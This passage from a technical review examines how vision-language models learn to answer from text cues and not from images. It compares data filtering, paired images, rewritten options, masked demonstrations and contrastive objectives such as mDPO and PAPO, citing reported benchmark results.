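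The MMBench results are odd. Dropping a random 30% of the examples lowered the score by 9.5 points, though Lee and Hwang cite an earlier finding that LLaVA keeps about 95% of its performance with half of its data. Adding the mask then recovered the whole loss without any more data. When they kept only the top 50% or 30% of examples, with the mask, scores were again about 56 or 57. Every version of the model scored either 56 to 58 or 65 to 66. A gradual change in how well the model processes images is unlikely to produce this pattern, but a change in how it writes multiple-choice answers might, since another model has to extract the chosen letter from each reply.

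The ablation doesn't test the mask on the full data or compare it with a random mask of the same size, so it can't show whether the mask helps by focusing training on visual words. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, another explanation is plausible. The mask removed words that the image made less likely, and some of these probably describe things that aren't in the picture, like the white cat in the answer paired with a photograph of a dog. Removing such words from the loss would stop the model from learning to invent details, even if most words that don't need the image stayed in.

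*Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) scores the examples in LLaVA-Instruct-150K by summing rather than averaging the visual dependence of each answer's tokens, which favours long answers. Most examples had positive totals. Dropping the lowest-scoring examples affected hallucination differently from dropping the highest-scoring ones. The paper recommends emphasising "image-negative" tokens, which seems to be the opposite of masking words with negative gains.

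### CVS and the effect of the question

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Question Really Matter?*, propose a score called Conditional Verdict Shift (CVS), which keeps the image in place and removes the question. They show a frozen model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an image and a proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is valid. They then ask again with the question included, and calculate

$$\mathrm{CVS}_{\mathrm{yes}} = \log\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid x, q, a)}{P(\text{yes} \mid x, a)}, \qquad \mathrm{CVS}_{\mathrm{no}} = \log\frac{P(\text{no} \mid x, q, a)}{P(\text{no} \mid x, a)}$$

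Sun and colleagues first keep the examples where the question makes "yes" more likely and "no" less likely, which are about 60% of the total. From these, they choose the ones with the lowest positive $\mathrm{CVS}_{\mathrm{yes}}$. If the question raises the probability of "yes" from 0.50 to 0.60, the score is 0.18, and if it raises it from 0.05 to 0.95, the score is 2.94. They would prefer the first example, because they argue that a large rise often means the wording of the question and answer fits together so well that the model can ignore the image.

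One of their high-scoring examples fits this argument. The question lists the steps for washing one's face and asks what comes next, and the correct answer repeats one of the listed steps word for word. But a question that needs the image could also produce a large rise, if the answer makes little sense without the question. A low score may only mean that the answer is clear without the question. In one low-scoring example, the answer is "The dog breed is a curly-coated retriever", which a judge can check against the photograph without seeing the question. CVS never removes the image, so it can't directly show whether a model needs the image.

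Sun and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B on small selections from two datasets. Vision-Flan has 187 human-annotated tasks, and The Cauldron combines 50 datasets, many of which have questions written from templates. The table gives the model's average score relative to training on all the data, which is set to 100.

| Dataset and share used | Random selection | CVS |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-Flan, 5% | 93.0 | 97.8 |
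| Vision-Flan, 10% | 95.3 | 103.5 |
| Vision-Flan, 15% | 93.8 | 104.9 |
| The Cauldron, 10% | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| The Cauldron, 20% | 88.0 | 87.1 |
| The Cauldron, 30% | 89.0 | 89.7 |
| The Cauldron, 50% | 91.8 | 92.2 |

With a tenth of Vision-Flan, CVS appears to beat the full dataset on average, but only because of two benchmarks, DocVQA and InfoVQA, which ask about documents and infographics. Accuracy on these rose from about 16% to about 21%, relative gains of 34% and 40%. Scores fell from 47.3% to 39.5% on GQA and from 52.1% to 44.0% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams. Without DocVQA and InfoVQA, the relative score would be 97.4 at 10% of the data and 98.8 at 15%, both below full-data training. Even random selections of Vision-Flan beat the full dataset on these two benchmarks, so some of the gain probably comes from less fine-tuning on Vision-Flan.

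The result also depends on the judge. With any of three other models as the judge, selections of 10% scored between 96 and 97, and selections of 15% scored about 98.5. These are better than random selection but worse than the full data. Choosing low scores over high ones did seem to matter, since the 10% of examples with the highest scores gave only 89.1.

On The Cauldron, CVS was no better than random selection at 10% and 20% of the data and less than a point better at 30% and 50%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the main problem in this dataset is repetition, and their score doesn't detect near-identical examples. Methods that group similar examples did slightly better at the larger sizes, but at 50% they too scored at least six points below training on the full dataset.

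### The Shortcut Score for traffic video

Korkut and colleagues' traffic-accident audit uses a graded Shortcut Score, which combines how confidently models choose the correct answer from the text alone with how much they need the video. If a model favours the correct answer without the video but becomes much more certain with it, the question can stay in the benchmark.

On VRU-Accident, the Shortcut Score kept about 50% more questions than B-Clean, the all-or-nothing filter in the same study, but the visual gain on the questions it kept was about five points smaller. These results are for test questions, so they don't show whether a model trained on such a selection would use the video more.

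### FineVision's test of filtering on ratings

The strongest evidence against selecting examples by their dependence on the image comes from FineVision, the open collection from the AI company Hugging Face. In a post announcing the dataset, Wiedmann and colleagues give the distribution of its ratings for visual dependency:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of turns | 11.0% | 20.4% | 2.6% | 24.2% | 41.8% |

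They trained a model with 460 million parameters on all the data, then repeated the training on only the turns that met a minimum rating. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, enough for almost two passes through the full collection. Across 11 benchmarks, the model trained on all the data had the best average rank, and each increase in the minimum rating made the average rank worse. They also tried filtering only in a later stage. After 20,000 steps on the full data, another 20,000 on highly rated turns brought no improvement over continuing with all of it.

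The same thing happened when they filtered by image correspondence, their rating of how well the image supports the question. Yet Wiedmann and colleagues report that this rating and visual dependency are strongly inversely correlated, so the two filters tend to remove different kinds of turns. Both filters produced the same order, with the strictest version of each last, which suggests that the models suffered from having less data or less variety, whichever turns the filter removed. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest much the same, adding that the turns came from datasets that people had already curated and that their judge models may have been too weak to recognise quality.

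These results are compatible with the VIG ablation, where training on the best 70% of examples beat training on a random 70% but lost to the full data on two of the four measures. FineVision's published comparison uses the full data, not random selections of the same size, so selecting by its ratings might still have beaten selecting at random. FineVision also didn't test a word-level mask, the step that put VIG training ahead of the full data on every measure.

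The ratings also differ from VIG in that the judge rated visual dependency from the question only, as the Hugging Face user lusxvr specifies in the post's source file. A judge that doesn't consider the answer can't rate an example with a yellow banana differently from one with a green banana, or detect that the recorded answer is wrong. VIG measures how a model's prediction of the recorded answer changes.

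FineVision's filter may also have removed turns that were valuable for other reasons. About 8.6 million of the dataset's 89 million turns have no image. If the judge gave them all the lowest rating, they would make up most of the 11% of turns with that rating, and even the mildest filter would have removed them. Lee and Hwang deliberately kept such examples. Another 20 million turns come from one chart dataset, PlotQA, and the judge tended to give charts low ratings, so stricter filters probably removed many chart-reading examples. Reading charts, documents or other text in images is central to five of the 11 benchmarks.

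The benchmarks also limit what the experiment can show about grounding. They include MMMU and ScienceQA, where knowledge from text can raise the score. None is a dedicated test of hallucination or misleading text, two areas where VIG training showed some of its clearest benefits. A model trained on the filtered turns could therefore have relied more on the image and still ranked lower.

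## Pairing, rewriting and masking examples instead of removing them

Filtering shrinks the training data, and FineVision's models ranked lower with each stricter filter. Developers can instead keep an example and change it so that the answer is harder to guess from the text. They can add a second image for which the same question has a different answer, rewrite the question or its options, or hide part of the input during training.

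### One question with two images

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) introduced VQA v2 to reduce the language priors in the first VQA dataset. The original question writers could see the pictures, so they asked whether there was a clock tower only when the picture showed one. Always answering "yes" to questions that began "Do you see a" scored 87%.

Workers balanced the dataset by looking at each question with the 24 pictures most similar to its original picture, then choosing one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new picture.

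Suppose the question is "Is the man standing?", and the man is standing in one picture and sitting in the other. A model without the pictures receives the same input both times. If it says "yes" with probability $p$, its expected score over the pair is

$$\frac{p + (1 - p)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

A model that always gives its most likely answer gets exactly one of the two right. On an open question such as "What sport is this?", it gets at most one right.

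The answers have to balance for each question. In the original VQA, "yes" was the answer to 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock", and a dataset could have that skew even with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers overall. Pairing also avoids the shortcut that a text-only filter created in the made-up banana set by leaving only green bananas. It would match every yellow banana with a green one and every green one with a yellow one, so each photograph would provide 1 bit of information about the colour instead of 0.47.

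For some questions, workers often couldn't find a real picture that would change the answer. Goyal and colleagues give the colour of a banana as an example. Workers gave up on 22% of all questions. For about another 9%, the most common answer for the new picture turned out to be the same as for the old one. If that 9% is a share of the paired questions, about 71% of the original questions ended up with two different answers.

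The table shows accuracy on the original and balanced data. The text-only network has nearly the same design as the deeper network but doesn't take the image as input.

| Model | Original training, original test | Original training, balanced test | Balanced training of similar size, balanced test | All balanced training data, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only network | 48.2% | 41.4% | 41.5% | 43.0% |
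| Deeper network | 54.4% | 47.6% | 49.2% | 51.6% |
| Network with attention (HieCoAtt) | 57.1% | 50.3% | 51.9% | 54.6% |
| 2016 challenge winner (MCB) | 60.4% | 54.2% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

On the balanced test, the text-only network's score fell by 6.8 points, and the scores of the networks with images fell by 6.1 to 6.8. This suggests that the networks with images had relied on much the same regularities as the text-only network, although they may also have had trouble telling the similar pictures apart.

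The results are direct evidence that training on the pairs can make a network use images more, but the effect is small. The deeper network's visual gain on the balanced test was 6.2 points after training on the original data, 7.8 after training on a similar amount of balanced data and 8.6 after training on all the balanced data. Goyal and colleagues also counted how often the network with attention gave the same answer to both pictures in a pair. Balanced training reduced that share from 59.9% to 49.4%, so the network still failed to distinguish the pictures about half the time.

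Some bias also remained. On the final test set, the text-only network scored 67.0% on yes/no questions, where perfect pairing would limit it to 50%. The unpaired questions and failed pairs explain part of the excess. The scoring rule probably explains some of the rest. It gives full credit for any answer that at least three of ten people gave, so "yes" and "no" can both get full credit when people disagree about a picture.

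Finding second photographs takes a lot of work, so later researchers generated the second example automatically. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2020) hides either the objects that matter most to the answer or the most important words in the question, then assigns a new answer. In an example from the follow-up, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021), hiding the word "tie" in a question changes the answer from "green" to "not green". The follow-up also trains the network to distinguish the original example from the altered one.

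These examples are easier to make than photographs but give the model less information, because "not green" only rules out one answer, whereas a VQA v2 pair provides a new correct one. Hiding an object also leaves a visible gap, and a network could learn to change its answer whenever it detects one, without learning anything about ties.

### Wrong options borrowed from other questions

*Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving* (Kulgod, Ye and colleagues at the self-driving car company Zoox, 2026) reports an extreme case of multiple-choice options giving away the answer. The questions ask what a particular road user is doing in a ten-second overhead clip, such as changing lanes or making a U-turn. Gemini 2.5 turned each clip's label into a question and a correct answer, then wrote three wrong options.

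The researchers inspected a sample by hand for obvious giveaways, such as differences in length, and checked that the correct answer was equally likely to be in any position. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.1% without the videos, compared with 25% for chance. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, on the questions with their videos. When they blanked the videos at test time, the model still scored 91.9% on questions that didn't offer "not visible" as an option. Human experts who could watch the clips scored 88.7% on a sample of the test questions.

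A text-only filter using any of the three off-the-shelf models would have missed most of this problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the three, but it beat chance by only 13 points, compared with 66.9 for the fine-tuned model.

Kulgod and colleagues kept the questions and correct answers but replaced the wrong options. For a clip of a lane change, their program picks three other manoeuvres and takes a correct answer for each from another clip. It then changes those answers to refer to the road user in the question. Every option now comes from a correct answer to some clip and was written by the same process, so the style of an option no longer shows whether it is right.

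They fine-tuned new models on the rewritten questions. In the table, accuracy with the video is measured on all the test questions, while text-only accuracy is measured only on those without the "not visible" option.

| Wrong options | Training | Accuracy with video | Text-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Gemini | Language model only | 93.8% | 91.9% |
| Borrowed | Language model only | 75.7% | 27.9% |
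| Borrowed | Language model only, with curriculum | 77.3% | 30.4% |
| Borrowed | Whole model | 88.1% | 29.5% |
| Borrowed | Whole model, with curriculum | 92.1% | 29.9% |

The margin over chance fell from 66.9 points to 2.9. The test set has only 1,796 questions, so sampling error could account for a point or two of the remaining margin.

Accuracy with the video also fell, from 93.8% to 75.7%. The first model had little need to learn to interpret overhead clips, which are rare in ordinary training data. When the researchers also trained the image encoder and adapter on the rewritten questions, accuracy with the video recovered to 88.1%. Text-only accuracy stayed near chance, so in this case removing the text cues did make the model rely on the video.

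Results on the questions that offered "not visible" as an option support this. With the video blanked, the model trained on borrowed options almost always chose "not visible", which is a sensible answer. The model trained on Gemini's options often chose a manoeuvre instead, and when "not visible" was one of the wrong options, it picked the correct manoeuvre 64.7% of the time.

The curriculum hides all the options from some training questions, so the model has to write the answer itself. The share of questions without options starts high and falls as training continues. At step $t$, it is

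$$x(t) = \max\left(d_{\min},\ d_{\max} - (d_{\max} - d_{\min})\left(\frac{t}{\tau}\right)^2\right)$$

With $d_{\max}$ at 100%, $d_{\min}$ at zero and $\tau$ at 670 steps, no question has options at first, a quarter have them by step 335 and all have them from step 670. (The published formula multiplies the square by $d_{\min}$ alone. With $d_{\min}$ at zero, the options would never return, which contradicts the paper's description.)

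The curriculum raised accuracy with the video by 1.6 points when only the language model was trained and by 4.0 points when the whole model was trained. Kulgod and colleagues write that it also made the model less sensitive to removing the video, which they interpret as better grounding. But text-only accuracy also rose, by 2.5 and 0.4 points respectively. The curriculum seems to have helped the model learn the task without making the text less useful to it.

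Borrowing answers works well here because every question has the same short list of possible answers, and the manoeuvres are about equally common. If 90% of the clips showed a lane change, a model could choose that option without the video, just as it can answer "yellow" to a question about a banana's colour without the image. Borrowing would also work badly across unrelated questions. For example, "a rope" might be the right answer to a question about climbing down a cliff, but it is easy to rule out as an answer to where someone is pouring oil.

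Developers can also reword the question. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) compares phrasings of questions about the same images, including a "vision-grounded" version meant to reveal less. GRPO training on 440 images with this phrasing raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on 100 held-out examples from 21.5% to 39.3%. The image encoder stayed frozen, so the model must have learned either to use the visual information it already received more effectively or to handle this kind of question better.

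### Demonstrations without a stated rule

Hiding text can also help when a model has to learn a task from its prompt. In visual in-context learning, the prompt contains a few solved examples, called demonstrations, each with an image and its label. The model has to work out the rule that connects the images to their labels and apply it to a new image.

Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Watch and Learn*, found that Qwen3-VL-8B often fails to do this. On two tasks, reading clocks and working out an arithmetic operation, it scored 99.8% when the demonstrations were written out as text. With images, it scored 78.3% if the instruction described the task and 44.8% if the instruction was generic. They call the description a textual shortcut, which is a broad use of "shortcut" because instructions are supposed to describe the task, but the description did make the demonstrations less necessary.

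The MIME training set has 23,578 puzzles with one to five demonstrations each. Some rules depend on the number of sides of a polygon, some use arithmetic on numbers at the corners of a triangle, and others involve changes to a grid, abstract shapes or counting objects. Every puzzle has the same general instruction, and the prompt never states the rule.

Shabtay and colleagues tested the puzzles with Qwen3-8B, a language model without vision, and report that it scored near chance on average. It scored above chance on the polygon puzzles (23.0%, where chance is 7.1%) and the triangle puzzles (11.5%, where chance is 4.5%), but a below-chance score on the abstract shapes (27.5%, where chance is 50%) offset these in the average. So some of the puzzles may still contain useful text cues, and a model fine-tuned on the text might find more.

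Fine-tuning on MIME raised average accuracy across 11 in-context tasks by 8.1 points for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, 15.1 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 18.0 for Granite-Vision-4.1-4B. To test whether hiding the rule mattered, the researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-VL-8B on the same puzzles with the rule added to the prompt. The table shows accuracy on five tasks with a generic instruction. The last column, calculated from the published changes, gives accuracy after the researchers shuffled the answers among the demonstrations.

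| Training | Two demonstrations | Four demonstrations | Four, with answers shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 66.6% | 35.7% |
| MIME with the rule stated | 69.6% | 78.9% | 36.1% |
| MIME | 74.5% | 88.6% | 36.3% |

Stating the rule cut the gain from 17.0 points to 12.1 with two demonstrations and from 22.0 to 12.3 with four. The puzzles were otherwise identical, so hiding the rule clearly helped. But more than half of the gain remained when the rule was stated, so much of the benefit came from practice with this kind of prompt. The demonstrations were important for that practice. When the researchers removed them from training and used only the final images with the rule in words, average accuracy on test prompts with one, two and four demonstrations was 61.5%, compared with 59.0% before training and 76.2% after training on MIME.

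Shuffling the answers brought all three models down to about 36%. Their gains from training therefore depended on demonstrations that matched each image with the right answer.

Shabtay and colleagues also propose DTAD (Demonstration Text Attention Dropout), which hides each demonstration's label with probability one half during training but keeps its image. Unlike VIG's loss masking, DTAD prevents the model from reading the hidden words. The researchers argue that a demonstration without a label can help only through its image, so the model must learn to use the image. However, many of the rules connect an image with a label, and hiding the label removes half of that evidence. With three demonstrations, all the labels disappear in one puzzle out of eight.

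DTAD made little difference to accuracy. Compared with ordinary training on MIME, its average was the same for Qwen3-VL-8B, 1.2 points lower for LLaVA-OneVision and 1.1 points higher for Granite-Vision. When the prompts used the benchmarks' own task descriptions, DTAD scored 1.3 to 4.9 points lower. It made Qwen3-VL-8B less sensitive to changes in prompt format and increased its attention to the demonstration images, although attention to an image doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on it.

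The benefits were also mostly limited to in-context learning. Qwen3-VL-8B's average on single-image benchmarks went from 76.1 to 76.4 after training on MIME. Retraining LLaVA-1.5-13B with MIME added to its usual data raised its in-context accuracy from 18.9% to 39.7%, compared with 21.5% after adding the same number of ordinary multi-image examples. With MIME, its score on POPE, which tests whether models can tell if particular objects are in a picture, rose only from 84.2 to 85.2. Training on MIME made these models better at learning from demonstration images, but there is little sign that they relied more on the image when answering ordinary questions.

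### Questions printed inside the image

In *VoQA*, An, Jiang and colleagues printed each question on its picture as a watermark instead of supplying it as separate text. They converted LLaVA's instruction data into 3.35 million such training examples and five existing benchmarks into 134,000 test examples.

All seven models tested did noticeably worse on the new format than on the ordinary versions of the benchmarks. Some described the picture and ignored the question, and others repeated the question without answering it. Fine-tuning on the new format helped moderately, but models still repeated questions or gave irrelevant answers. Training a model to copy out the question before answering worked better. With this method, Qwen2-VL-2B averaged about 72% across the five benchmarks.

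Printing the question on the picture means a model must process the image to answer, but it can still ignore everything in the image except the question. It can read "What colour is the banana?" and answer "yellow" without checking the fruit. This is easier if the model copies out the question first, because it then has the question as ordinary text when it answers.

The usual text-only test doesn't work when the question is printed in the image, because removing the image also removes the question. A better test would keep the printed question and blank out the rest of the picture. An and colleagues found that two image encoders, SigLIP and CLIP, performed similarly on ordinary questions, but SigLIP did more than 15% better on printed ones. This suggests that much of the added difficulty comes from reading the question, which is a different skill from understanding the scene.

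### Training on the difference between intact and damaged images

Another approach leaves the text alone and rewards a model for responding differently when part of the image is missing. One of the first such methods, *mDPO*, was developed to address a problem with DPO. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Bunny-v1.0-3B, on 10,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, once with the images and once without, and the two versions did about equally well on MMHal, the hallucination test. Both answers in a DPO pair belong to the same image, so a model can learn which kind of answer people prefer without checking either against the image.

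Their method, mDPO, adds pairs in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. For a preferred answer $a$ to a question $q$ about an image $x$, define

$$s(x) = \beta \log \frac{p(a \mid x, q)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x, q)}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training and $\beta$ sets the scale. The score is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The new loss compares the original image with a damaged one, $x'$:

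$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x) - s(x')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x'$ is a random crop covering less than 20% of the original. The loss falls as the answer becomes more likely with the full image relative to the crop. A model could also widen this gap while making the answer less likely with both images, so mDPO adds an "anchor", $-\log \sigma(s(x))$, which rewards keeping $s(x)$ above zero. The total loss is the sum of these two terms and the usual DPO loss. Image-DPO and several other methods use similar comparisons.

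On MMHal, 56% of Bunny's answers contained a hallucination after ordinary DPO, compared with 42% after mDPO. Removing the image comparison from mDPO raised the figure to 53%, and removing the anchor raised it to 48%, so both parts helped. LLaVA-1.5 7B improved less, with a rate of 57% before training, 65% after DPO and 54% after mDPO. On another benchmark, AMBER, Bunny mentioned 67.4% of the objects in the pictures after mDPO, compared with 74.1% after DPO, so some of the reduction in hallucination may come from shorter or more cautious descriptions.

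*Staying VIGILant* (2026) argues that this kind of comparison suits DPO better than GRPO, which would need to generate extra answers without the image. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, avoid that cost. Their method, PAPO, samples answers as GRPO does, then calculates how likely the same answers would be if a random 60% of the image's patches were hidden. The training objective is

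$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{PAPO}} = \mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(o \mid x, q)\ \|\ p(o \mid x', q)\big) - \eta_1 H(p) - \eta_2 H(p')$$

where $o$ is a sampled answer with its reasoning, $x'$ is the masked image, and $p$ and $p'$ are the model's predictions with the intact and masked images. Training maximises this quantity. The KL term grows as masking changes the predictions more, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The two entropy terms, weighted by $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, discourage the model from becoming very uncertain.

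The table gives average accuracy on all the benchmarks and on those that the researchers judged to depend most on the image.

| Model | GRPO, all | PAPO, all | GRPO, image-dependent | PAPO, image-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.9% | 49.9% | 43.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.8% | 61.7% | 54.1% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 46.8% | 49.3% | 44.0% | 46.7% |

The paper reports relative improvements of up to 17.5%, but that figure comes from a comparison with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, in a run where the DAPO model collapsed late in training. The gains over GRPO are 2 to 3 points. Most of the 7B model's gain on image-dependent tasks comes from one counting benchmark, where its score rises from 73.9% to 89.8%. Its average score on the other three rises by 1.7 points.

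Of 200 errors made by a 3B model trained with GRPO, 67% came from misreading the image. PAPO reduced such errors by 30.5%, which suggests that it improves perception as well as scores.

### Changing the answer without seeing better

These objectives reward a difference between two predictions, and a model can increase that difference by getting worse on the damaged image. In mDPO, the image loss is 0.69 if $s(x)$ and $s(x')$ both start at zero. If training then lowers $s(x')$ to −2 and leaves $s(x)$ unchanged, the loss falls to 0.13, although the model is no more likely to give the right answer with the intact image. The anchor doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on the intact image.

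The KL term in PAPO has the same weakness. Suppose a model is certain that a banana in a clear photograph is yellow, and gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 when the banana is hidden. The KL divergence is $\log(1/0.9) \approx 0.11$. If the model learns to lower that probability to 0.1 whenever part of the picture is masked, the divergence rises to 2.30, but the model's vision hasn't improved and its guess about the hidden banana is much worse. Its visual gain would also rise if the test used masked images, because its score on them would fall.

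Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* that a model trained with methods such as mDPO can learn to reject a cropped or noisy picture because it looks damaged, without comparing the answer with the details of the image. Some of mDPO's own results are consistent with this. With an unrelated photograph as $x'$, which is even easier to reject, 40.7% of Bunny's descriptions included an object that wasn't there, compared with 27.0% with crops and 44.3% with ordinary DPO.

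PAPO can fail more visibly. With $\gamma$ at 0.04, the 3B model's average accuracy fell to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% under GRPO alone. Without the entropy terms, the 7B model collapsed at 0.02 and began to fill its reasoning with unrelated words, so the odd behaviour spread beyond masked images. The collapse happened sooner with completely black images, perhaps because they are the easiest to recognise.

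Wang, Guo and colleagues added the entropy terms because they noticed that the model became more uncertain with both intact and masked images as it collapsed. These terms prevented the collapse at 0.02 but not at 0.04. They also don't rule out the milder failure, in which a model gives confident but strange answers to masked images and normal answers to intact ones. PAPO's better scores on intact images show that it taught the models something more useful than that, but not how much of the KL term's growth came from better vision.

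One solution is to return to pairs like those in VQA v2. Wu, Sun and colleagues use two images that differ in an object, an attribute, a count or a position, each with its own correct answer. The model learns to prefer each answer with its matching image, so neither image is always the wrong one. Many of the second images are synthetic, and if these were always wrong, a model could learn to reject any image that shows signs of editing.

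They collected more than 11,000 such pairs. Training on these improved LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B's hallucination results by more than 20%, with a slight loss on ScienceQA, where images matter little. The method did better than mDPO, but mDPO used a different training dataset, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new objective from that of the better pairs.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, point out a mathematical problem as well. In the theory behind DPO, the reward for an answer is $s(x)$ plus a term $\beta \log Z(x, q)$ that depends on the image and question. That term cancels when two answers share an image, but comparing two images leaves

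$$\beta \log \frac{Z(x, q)}{Z(x', q)}$$

which methods such as mDPO ignore. The missing term shifts the target by an unknown amount for each example. Deng and colleagues solve this by putting both images in one prompt and telling the model which one to answer about. The preferred and rejected answers then share the same input, and the term cancels again. They also make small, local edits to the images so that the rest of the scene stays nearly the same. Their method had the best overall results on five benchmarks, and the edited images improved other training methods too.

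Newer reinforcement learning methods limit what a model can gain by changing its answers to damaged images. *Same Answer, Different Evidence* (2026) rewards answers that agree with the majority of the model's own answers, then scales the reward by how much less likely the reasoning becomes when the image regions it relied on are hidden. It caps the effect of each word, unlike the KL term in PAPO, which has no cap. *CPPO* (2026) uses two altered images, one that keeps the important information and one that removes it. On words that depend on the image, it trains the model to keep its prediction for the first image and change it for the second. As long as the two alterations look alike, reacting to any sign of damage doesn't help the model.

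## Why shortcuts form even in filtered data

Before training, a text-only filter removes the questions that its judge can answer from the text alone. A model trained on the remaining questions may still learn to use cues in the text that the judge did not use. Shin and colleagues measured how often this happens by fine-tuning video models on filtered questions and then testing them without the videos.

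### Fine-tuning on questions that the base model failed

The training questions came from Something-Something v2 (SSv2), a dataset of short clips in which people do simple things with everyday objects. Each clip is labeled with an action template, such as "Pushing [X] from left to right". Shin and colleagues used 47 templates in 16 families, and the templates in a family differ only in what happens over time. The correct option is the clip's template with the object's name filled in. The wrong options are other templates with the same object, so a viewer has to follow the motion to choose between them.

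The wording of the questions gave the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, very little help. The published counts imply that before filtering, it answered about 28% of the evaluation questions correctly without the videos, compared with about 26% by chance. The filter removed from both the training and evaluation data every question that the model got right in all three attempts. This lowered its text-only accuracy to 19.3%.

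Shin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the remaining 57,000 questions with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. They also tested the model on Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and freely written questions, which they filtered in the same way. The fine-tuned scores are averages over three runs.

| Test set | Model | Accuracy with video | Text-only accuracy | Visual gain (points) |
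|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSv2 | Base | 49.1% | 19.3% | 29.8 |
| SSv2 | Fine-tuned | 89.6% | 49.8% | 39.8 |
| Perception Test | Base | 61.1% | 21.3% | 39.8 |
| Perception Test | Fine-tuned | 61.1% | 38.3% | 22.8 |

On SSv2, the model got better at using the videos and also learned to answer half the questions without them. On Perception Test, its accuracy with the video didn't change, but its text-only accuracy rose by 17 points. Shin and colleagues conclude that the model had come to rely partly on the shortcut instead of the video.

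Stopping early would not have prevented this, because text-only accuracy on SSv2 was already far above chance after one pass through the data. It was also far above chance with only 1,000 training questions. The researchers repeated the experiment with six other video models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and text-only accuracy rose by at least 20 points in all six.

Part of each rise could occur without a shortcut, because the filter left the base model below chance and random guessing would bring its accuracy back up to chance. That accounts for about 6 points on SSv2 and 12 on Perception Test, where questions have three options. The fine-tuned model finished 24 points above chance on SSv2 but only 5 above on Perception Test, so the evidence that the shortcut carried over to new questions is weaker than it appears from the 17-point rise on Perception Test.

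The model's confidence is better evidence that something carried over. Shin and colleagues measured the entropy of its predictions on Perception Test as a share of the maximum, which a model reaches when it gives every option the same probability. Without the video, the base model's entropy was about 82% of the maximum and the fine-tuned model's was 33%. Fine-tuning had made the model confident, even though its answers were only slightly more accurate than guessing.

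Withholding a video also changes the format of the input, which could distort the results. To check this, the researchers left the video in place but blocked the connections that carry information from it into the model's processing of the words. The fine-tuned model scored 49.5% on SSv2 and 38.4% on Perception Test, almost exactly its text-only scores.

### What the model may have learned

Shin and colleagues don't identify the cues, and they argue that such cues are hard to define, but their appendix describes one strong candidate. Eight of the 16 families have only two templates, so the researchers added two options from outside the family to make four. The added options are never correct, so a model that learned to rule them out would have to choose between only two.

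These eight families supply 3,433 of the 8,016 evaluation questions. Ruling out the added options and guessing otherwise would give

$$\frac{3433 \times 0.5 + 618 \times 0.333 + 3965 \times 0.25}{8016} \approx 36\%$$

where the 618 questions have three options and the other 3,965 have four. This cue alone could explain more than 40% of the model's margin over chance. The model may also have learned which templates are most common in each family.

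Some of what the model learned may be sound knowledge. One template describes an object as "falling like a feather or paper", which is a sensible choice if the object is a tissue. Shin and colleagues count any rise in text-only accuracy as part of the shortcut, so their figures would include gains from such knowledge.

### What training can find and a judge can't

A made-up example shows why the filter misses such cues. In a set of 10,000 four-option questions, people wrote the correct options and a language model wrote the wrong ones. In 8,000 questions, the correct option begins with "The person" and the wrong ones begin with "Someone". In the other 2,000, all four options begin with "Someone". The text contains no other clues.

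An untrained judge has no reason to prefer either phrase, so it guesses. If its three attempts are independent, it gets all of them right on one question in 64, and the filter discards about 156 questions. The phrase still marks the correct option in 80% of those that remain. A fine-tuned model can choose "The person" wherever it appears and guess elsewhere, for a text-only accuracy of

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 85\%$$

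This rule greatly reduces the training loss. Guessing among four options gives a loss of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ per question, and using the phrase alone reduces the average to $0.2 \times 1.39 \approx 0.28$. The same rule works on thousands of questions, while learning to follow the motion in the videos is much harder.

A person checking the questions one at a time would probably miss the cue too. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that such patterns are visible only across a whole dataset, which is what a model trains on.

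Brown and colleagues found a similar effect when they fine-tuned another video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 unfiltered questions made from the same templates as VSI-Bench. Its score on that benchmark rose by 20.4 points with the videos (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without them (from 25.9 to 44.7).

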